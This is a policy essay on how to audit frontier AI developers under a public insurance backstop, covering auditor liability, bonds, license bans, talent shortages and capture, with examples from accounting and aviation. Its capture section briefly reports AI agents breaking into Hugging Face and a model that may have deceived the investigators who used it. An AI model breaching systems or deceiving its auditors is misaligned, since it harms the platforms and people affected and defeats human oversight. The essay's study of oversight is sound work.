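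Suppose an honest auditor worth $20 million earns $300,000 a year, a 15% profit on $2 million in fees. If a disaster happens, a court has a 30% chance of blaming the auditor and taking everything it owns. Auditing a developer with a 1% yearly chance of disaster then has an expected cost of $60,000 a year, so the work is still profitable. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the expected cost rises to $300,000 and cancels the profit.

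The auditor could accept the job and fail the developer, which would remove most of the risk that victims would sue. That would be the right result if the developer was unsafe. But some developers build models with dangerous abilities and protect them well, and an auditor afraid of being sued might fail those too. An office that assigned auditors could reduce this problem by paying more for difficult audits.

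Nuclear power also provides an argument for making only one party liable. The Price-Anderson Act directs claims to the plant operator's cover, whoever caused the accident, so suppliers do not each need to insure against the same disaster. An AI law could similarly let victims claim from the developer's insurers and the backstop without first proving that an auditor was careless.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless oppose blanket immunity. They recommend a "safe harbor" that gives limited protection to auditors that act in good faith and follow established best practices, and a court could check afterward whether an auditor had done so. They warn against a liability gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that the audit covered. A backstop could easily create this gap. If the law limited the developer's liability to its insurance and made the auditor immune,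 insurers would pay $1 billion of the damages from a $20 billion disaster, taxpayers would pay $19 billion, and the developer and auditor would pay nothing, though both had judged the model safe.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity also leaves out the lawsuit that Brundage and colleagues give as their example, in which a developer sues over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price, because that loss comes from the report and not from a catastrophe. An IVO would have little to fear from the victims of a false pass but could still face an expensive suit from a developer it had failed, which favors leniency. A backstop should instead protect auditors from developers that dislike honest findings, while keeping some liability for careless approvals.

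### An auditor can lose only what it has

Even full liability would do little to make a small auditor more careful. Suppose an auditor worth $20 million could spend $500,000 on extra tests that would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The table assumes that a court would always hold the auditor liable if it skipped the tests.

| Loss from the disaster | Expected loss the tests prevent | Expected saving to the auditor |
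|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| $100 million | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $20,000 |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20,000 |

If the possible loss is $20 billion, the tests are worth far more than they cost. But the auditor can lose at most $100 million, so it saves only $20,000 by running them. It would need to have $500 million at stake for the tests to pay for themselves. A large accounting firm might have that much, but it could put its AI work in a separate company with few assets.

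A scheme could require auditors to carry professional liability insurance, as the EU requires of the bodies that certify medical devices. The insurer would then have a reason to watch the auditor's work. But $500 million of cover would be expensive. Trout found that insurers would charge AI developers at least 6% of the policy limit each year for catastrophe cover. An auditor's policy should cost less, because it would pay only if the auditor was at fault. Even at a tenth of that rate, a $500 million policy would cost $3 million a year, more than the average auditor in the illustrative scheme earns in fees. A $20 million policy at the same rate would cost $120,000.

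An auditor's insurance also weakens the penalty for carelessness, because the insurer pays before the auditor does. The scheme could require the auditor to pay the first part of any claim. The scheme would also have to check what the policy covers, since professional policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If an auditor closed, there might be no cover for a false pass that came to light five years later.

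### Caps, bonds and loss of a license

A cap on liability makes insurance easier for auditors to buy, but a low cap can make the threat of liability trivial. In Germany, the auditor of a listed company could owe that company at most €4 million in damages per audit, unless the misconduct was intentional. In 2020 the payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. The cap for one audit was about 0.2% of the missing money.

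Germany changed the law in 2021.

| Audited company | Old cap | New cap for ordinary negligence | New cap for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | €4 million | €16 million | None |
| Unlisted banks and insurers | €1 million | €4 million | €32 million |
| Other companies | €1 million | €1.5 million | €12 million |

The new caps do not apply to EY's old audits. Wirecard's insolvency administrator has sued EY for about €1.5 billion, and most of that claim can succeed only if he shows that EY acted intentionally. The caps also do not determine when investors can sue.

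An AI scheme could copy the distinction between ordinary and gross negligence. Capping liability for ordinary negligence at $20 million would cost the public almost nothing if the auditor had only $20 million anyway, and an insurer could price the capped liability. Removing the cap for reckless or deliberate falsehoods would matter more for large firms, which have more to lose. The law should set the cap, because a developer that hired its own auditor could otherwise agree to a much lower one in the contract.

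Smaller penalties that do not depend on a disaster may deter carelessness better. The scheme could make each auditor deposit a $5 million bond, and take the bond and the year's $2 million in fees if a back-check proved that the auditor had invented a test. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $1.4 million. This is well above the $400,000 an auditor might save by skipping half the work on an audit, but less than the $5 million that leniency can be worth to an auditor chosen by its client. Bonds would therefore work best for auditors that the state assigns.

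With a bond, the scheme can collect even if the auditor has no money, because it already holds the cash. A bond also makes entry harder for new firms, since $5 million is a quarter of the assets of an auditor with $20 million. The scheme could reduce that burden by paying interest on the deposit or accepting a bank guarantee.

Losing a license can hurt even an auditor with no assets. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over Wirecard and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years. The ban probably put more than €500,000 of income at risk, though EY could keep its existing clients. A regulator might hesitate to close one of only four AI auditors, and the staff of a closed firm could open another under a new name. The regulator could instead ban the lead auditor who signed the false report and let the rest of the firm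 keep working.

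## Too few auditors, and the risk of capture

Assigning auditors, rotating them, back-checking them and banning the bad ones all require enough auditors, and very few people can examine a leading AI developer. A small auditing industry creates three risks. The first is a shortage, which makes audits late or shallow. The second is concentration, where each firm does so much of the work that banning one would halt the scheme. The third is capture, where auditors, developers and rule-makers share so many employees, funders and opinions that audits come to serve the AI industry. Reducing one risk can increase another. For example, hiring developers' former employees eases a shortage but makes capture more likely.

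### The people available

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute was the largest, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had far fewer resources. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20 people.

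METR had 35 people in August, according to JRJ's *Unable to Hire Even at $500,000 a Year, the AI Safety Industry Faces a Talent Shortage* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find enough qualified people. METR's job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered $286,000 to $503,000 a year. METR sought about $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). At those salaries, $5 million would pay 10 to 17 evaluators if none of it went to other costs.

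Even a few hundred people overstates the supply for any one audit. Some of them work for governments and are not for hire. Others are specialists who cannot replace one another. For example, SecureBio assesses biological risks, while Transluce focuses on tests that use a model's internal workings.

The laws already passed create little demand by comparison. Only Illinois requires safety audits, one a year from each of a handful of developers. Developers have promised more than the law requires. Signers of a White House accord pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

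A backstop would add much more work. At METR's advertised pay, the $1 million fee for an AAL-2 audit would cover a year's salary for 2 to 3.5 evaluators, so the illustrative scheme's ten audits would occupy about 20 to 35 people. Adding two full back-checks and five separate Illinois audits at the same price would raise the total to between 34 and 60. If the scheme required AAL-3 audits at $5 million a year per developer, those audits alone would occupy 50 to 87 people across the five developers.

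Close access also requires many staff. Six of METR's 35 employees work inside Anthropic, so sending six to each of five developers would take 30. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover the industry at the lower assurance levels by drawing on other firms and universities, but could not immediately meet universal demand for the highest level.

### What a shortage looks like

A law can demand more checks than auditors can supply, as happened with medical devices in Europe. The EU adopted stricter device rules in 2017, partly in response to the PIP breast-implant scandal. Certifiers had to qualify again under tougher standards, and many took years to do so or left the market. By October 2022, manufacturers had made 8,120 applications under the main new regulation, and certifiers had issued only 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the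 first five months of 2024.

Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found unsafe, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a certifier by May 2024 and sign a contract with one by that September. Its device also had to keep meeting the old rules and pose no unacceptable risk. These conditions kept manufacturers from ignoring the new law, but patients had to wait longer for the stricter checks that the scandal had prompted.

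A shortage of AI auditors is more likely to lead to shallow audits than to long delays, because developers will not hold back a new model for years. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model and sometimes get only days. Small groups may also lack the staff to handle their own security. Ottenheimer noted in *METR DFIR Role* (2026) that METR disclosed the theft of an access key, which someone used to spend about $600,000 of computing credits over three weeks before METR noticed.

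### When a firm is too important to ban

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. After Enron collapsed, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice over the destruction of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

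Four large firms remained, and the authorities became more careful with them. In 2005 KPMG admitted to fraud in selling tax shelters. The Justice Department accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of prosecuting the firm. Many observers attributed this decision to fear of losing another auditor. Even a temporary ban can put an audit firm out of business. In 2006 Japan's regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four largest audit firms, from most of its audit work for two months. Clients left, and the firm closed the next year.

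A 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office found that 82% of large American public companies saw their choice of auditor as limited to three or fewer firms. The illustrative AI scheme would start with four auditors.

If auditors know that there are too few of them for the regulator to ban any, the threat of losing a license stops working. An average auditor in the scheme that lost its license would lose $12.5 million in fees over five years, while leniency can be worth $5 million to an auditor that its client chose. If the regulator revoked the license in only 30% of proven cases, the expected loss would be at most $3.75 million, even with back-checks that exposed every false pass, and the auditor would still gain more from leniency.

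The scheme could make the threat believable by paying for spare capacity. Ten audits and two back-checks make 12 jobs a year. If each of the four auditors could do four jobs instead of three, the loss of one would still leave enough capacity for all 12. The spare capacity for four jobs would cost at most $4 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of a false pass. But in a shortage, auditors may be unable to find the extra staff at any price.

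Moving staff to other firms when their own loses its license would be cheaper than keeping some auditors idle. Many of Andersen's partners and staff joined other firms, often bringing their clients with them. A scheme could prepare for such moves by requiring auditors to store their files where the administrator can reach them, and by banning contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. Staff who had done nothing wrong could then finish their audits under another firm's supervision.

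### Evidence of capture

METR has drawn much of the criticism about capture, partly because it works with so many developers. It investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

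METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR could not meet the independence rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff.

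The conditions of the OpenAI investigation raise similar doubts. According to Ottenheimer's account of METR's report, investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with data OpenAI had assembled, and used about $400,000 in credits donated by OpenAI. OpenAI could redact the report, and its comments on "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" led to changes. Some of this was unavoidable, since nobody else had the data, but a levy could have paid for the credits.

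Auditors also help write the rules. METR has advised AI companies on their safety policies and contributed to the AEF-1 standard. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write Brundage and colleagues' proposal, and all three organizations could do the audits it recommends. The few people who understand the work are bound to help set its standards. But an auditor that helped write a developer's policy may be slow to call it inadequate, much as Andersen audited work it had helped Enron design. Unlike Andersen, which Enron paid, METR has not accepted funding from AI companies.

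None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and some evidence points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to draw attention to this. Still, readers must trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence for them.

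Shared opinions may be harder to correct than friendships. Curi reports criticism of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Such ties could make auditors stricter with developers, but could also leave them all looking for the same few dangers. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluations with access to private information mostly cover deception by models and biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. A backstop might also have to pay if a faulty update to a popular model caused $20 billion of ordinary business losses, and few evaluators specialize in such failures.

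Outsiders can notice what an established group of testers misses. Raji and colleagues say that the US standards agency tested face-recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after outside researchers did an audit, and reported that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

### Strict rules and a small pool

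Strict independence rules can reduce capture by excluding people with ties to the industry, but they also shrink the pool of auditors. Suppose 200 specialists would be willing to audit developers. If 40% own shares in an AI developer, and a quarter of the rest stopped working for one within the past two years, a rule excluding both groups would leave 90 people. If those 90 were divided evenly among four firms and six specialties, each firm would have fewer than four people per specialty.

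Excluding people only from audits of the company they have ties to would remove far fewer auditors. If each of the 110 people with ties had them to one developer, and the ties were spread evenly across the five developers, each audit would lose 22 people and keep 178. But an auditor with shares in a rival could still take part. Since the U.S. House of Representatives bill requires IVOs to be independent of the whole AI industry, regulators could choose the broader exclusion, but they would have to decide how many auditors they were willing to lose.

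Governments could also make it easier for experts to sell their shares in AI developers. American officials who must sell investments to avoid a conflict of interest can postpone the capital gains tax, and Congress could offer auditors the same terms. This would help little while a developer is private and its shares are hard to sell, but it would help more once the developer is listed on a stock exchange.

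Large firms could supply more people, but they often have bigger commercial ties to developers. Anthropic has named Accenture, a consulting company, as one of its evaluators, and Accenture also has a large business helping companies adopt Anthropic's models. Even if Anthropic paid nothing for an evaluation, a harsh report could threaten that business. If auditors were banned from consulting for covered developers, such a firm would have to choose between auditing and its other work, and auditing would probably earn it less.

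### Finding more auditors

Subcontracting would let a lead auditor bring in scarce specialists. Brundage and colleagues would also use it to get narrow technical help from people who had recently left a developer. But a subcontractor with a conflict of interest could then do the real work while the lead only lent its name. The lead's signature would guard against this only if the lead knew enough to challenge the specialists.

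The FRONTIER Act would make subcontractors follow the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the IVO that hired them. This closes a loophole, but it also means IVOs could not use subcontracting to bring in experts whom the conflict rules exclude. Subcontracting can also hide concentration. If all four lead auditors hire the same biology group, a mistake by that group could affect every audit in the scheme.

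Universities have many researchers with the right technical skills. Brundage and colleagues propose training some of them, awarding tiered credentials, and giving limited tasks to people who have not yet earned one. Training would make the shortage worse at first. If 30 experienced auditors spent a fifth of their time teaching, the scheme would lose six person-years of work in the first year. If they trained 30 academics who could each do half an expert's work, the scheme would gain 15 person-years the next year. Training would need to begin well before the first audits were due. The scheme would also have to check for conflicts of interest, since many academics hope to work for AI companies or receive money from them.

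Automated tools could save more time by monitoring a model for unannounced changes, repeating standard tests and searching millions of records for signs of trouble. Repeatable tests also make back-checks cheaper. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

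But the best tools may come from the companies being audited. According to Ottenheimer, METR analyzed evidence in the Hugging Face investigation with an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, and said it could not rule out that the model had deceived it. An auditor could use models from a different developer, or models it can run on its own computers, and have people check a random sample of the results. That would reduce the danger but use up some of the time the tools save.

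### An overseer of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the PCAOB. Congress created the PCAOB after Enron to set standards for financial auditors, inspect their work and punish violations. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but these findings still show why licensing auditors is not enough on its own.

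The PCAOB also shows how capture can spread to the overseer. KPMG hired some of the PCAOB's employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed and revised their work on some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI overseer would recruit from an even smaller group, and its staff would know which back-checks an auditor should prepare for. It would need a cooling-off period for departing employees and would probably have to pay them during that time.

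Brundage and colleagues would make the overseer a nonprofit so that it could pay higher salaries than the government does. They would also fill much of its board with people from outside both AI and auditing. A small, separate overseer seems worth the expense. With only ten audits a year, the office that assigns auditors could do the overseer's work more cheaply, but it would be judging firms that it had licensed and chosen itself, and might hesitate to expose its own mistakes.

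### Government inspectors

The state could also employ inspectors directly. Stein and colleagues studied nine American audit regimes and found that public bodies do more of the auditing where information is sensitive, checks are expensive, risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also do more where a few companies dominate the industry. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and public bodies oversee the auditors.

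Frontier AI resembles aviation on all these measures. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that use a model's internal workings. Private auditors could examine companies' management and security, and test models from outside. The researchers did not measure which regimes worked best, so their study shows how governments usually divide the work but is not evidence that this division improves safety.

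By one estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of government staff, about as many specialists as the whole field has now. A government that hired that many quickly would take most of them from private auditors. It would also struggle to compete on pay, since the ordinary US federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000, well below METR's lowest advertised salary for an evaluator.

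An agency with too few experts may end up relying on the companies it oversees. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated more and more of its work to Boeing. The company certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

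A small government team could still be useful if it concentrated on back-checks and the most sensitive tests. Four to seven evaluators could do two full back-checks a year if these needed the same staff as two AAL-2 audits. The team would also give the state experts of its own, who could tell whether a private auditor's excuse was plausible.

### When to start the scheme

To avoid requiring audits that nobody can supply, the FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers a year to hire an IVO, starting when the government licenses the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". But licensing an IVO with room for only one client would start that year for every developer. If five developers needed an IVO and only two could get one, the other three could face daily fines, because the bill makes no exception for them. The simpler compliance audit would be due a year after enactment, whether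 or not there were enough auditors.

The bill would also require the GAO to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, the barriers to entry and the industry's influence over them. A backstop could use the report to decide when to begin and how many developers to admit. If auditors could do six audits a year, for example, the backstop could admit three developers that each needed two. A scheme that used every auditor from the start could never ban one, so the GAO should count only the capacity that remains after setting aside enough for back-checks and the loss of one firm.

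If developers were admitted in phases, the first would gain an advantage, because customers and lenders would value public cover. The law should therefore fix the order in advance, perhaps by lottery among developers that applied on time. Admitting the most dangerous developers first would put scarce auditors where they could prevent the most harm, but those developers would also be the most likely to fail.

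### When no auditor is free

Even in a well-planned scheme, a developer will sometimes be ready for its audit when no qualified auditor is available. The state could then refuse cover, grant it provisionally at a higher price, or accept a weaker audit.

In theory, refusing cover to developers still waiting for an audit protects public money best. But if the law also barred uninsured developers from operating, a safe company would have to close because of a shortage of auditors it did not cause. Rivals that already had cover would gain, and might hire auditors away to prolong its wait.

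How bad the alternatives are depends on how dangerous an unsafe developer is. Suppose one developer in ten is unsafe and has a 2% yearly chance of disaster, compared with 1% for a safe developer. Suppose also that an AAL-2 audit passes 20% of unsafe developers, an AAL-1 audit passes 50%, and both wrongly fail 10% of safe ones.

| Basis for six months of cover | Chance that a covered developer is unsafe | State's expected cost per developer |
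|---|---|---|
| Passed an AAL-2 audit | 2.4% | $97.3 million |
| Passed an AAL-1 audit | 5.8% | $100.5 million |
| No audit | 10% | $104.5 million |

The AAL-1 audit is worth doing because it reduces the state's expected cost by about $4 million and costs at most $600,000. If an unsafe developer instead had a 10% yearly chance of disaster, the audit would cut the cost of six months of cover from $181 million to $145 million. A quick audit like this is therefore most valuable when the state is most uncertain about the danger.

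A higher price should discourage developers from prolonging the wait. A developer saves $10 million by going six months without the $20 million safeguard. The scheme could collect a $15 million deposit and return it if the later AAL-2 audit found that the safeguard had been in place throughout. A safe developer would normally get its money back. An unsafe one would have an 80% chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of $12 million, which is more than the $10 million it saved.

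The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more lenient. Developers that sign it promise to use independent outside evaluators, but may proceed without one if they cannot find anyone qualified. They must start looking early, for example by issuing a public call for 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. This exception may be reasonable for a voluntary code with no public money at stake. In a backstop, it would reward a developer that offered a low fee or unattractive terms and then reported that nobody had applied, so the office that assigns auditors should search for them.

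If an audit was late, the office could also let a developer keep its cover for models that had already passed, but require a full audit before covering a much more capable model. A new entrant could get provisional cover for its existing products after an AAL-1 audit. Provisional cover should end on a fixed date, perhaps after six months. The office should allow at most one extension, and only if the developer had applied on time and given auditors the access they asked for. Otherwise developers might rely on repeated extensions, as many European device makers did.
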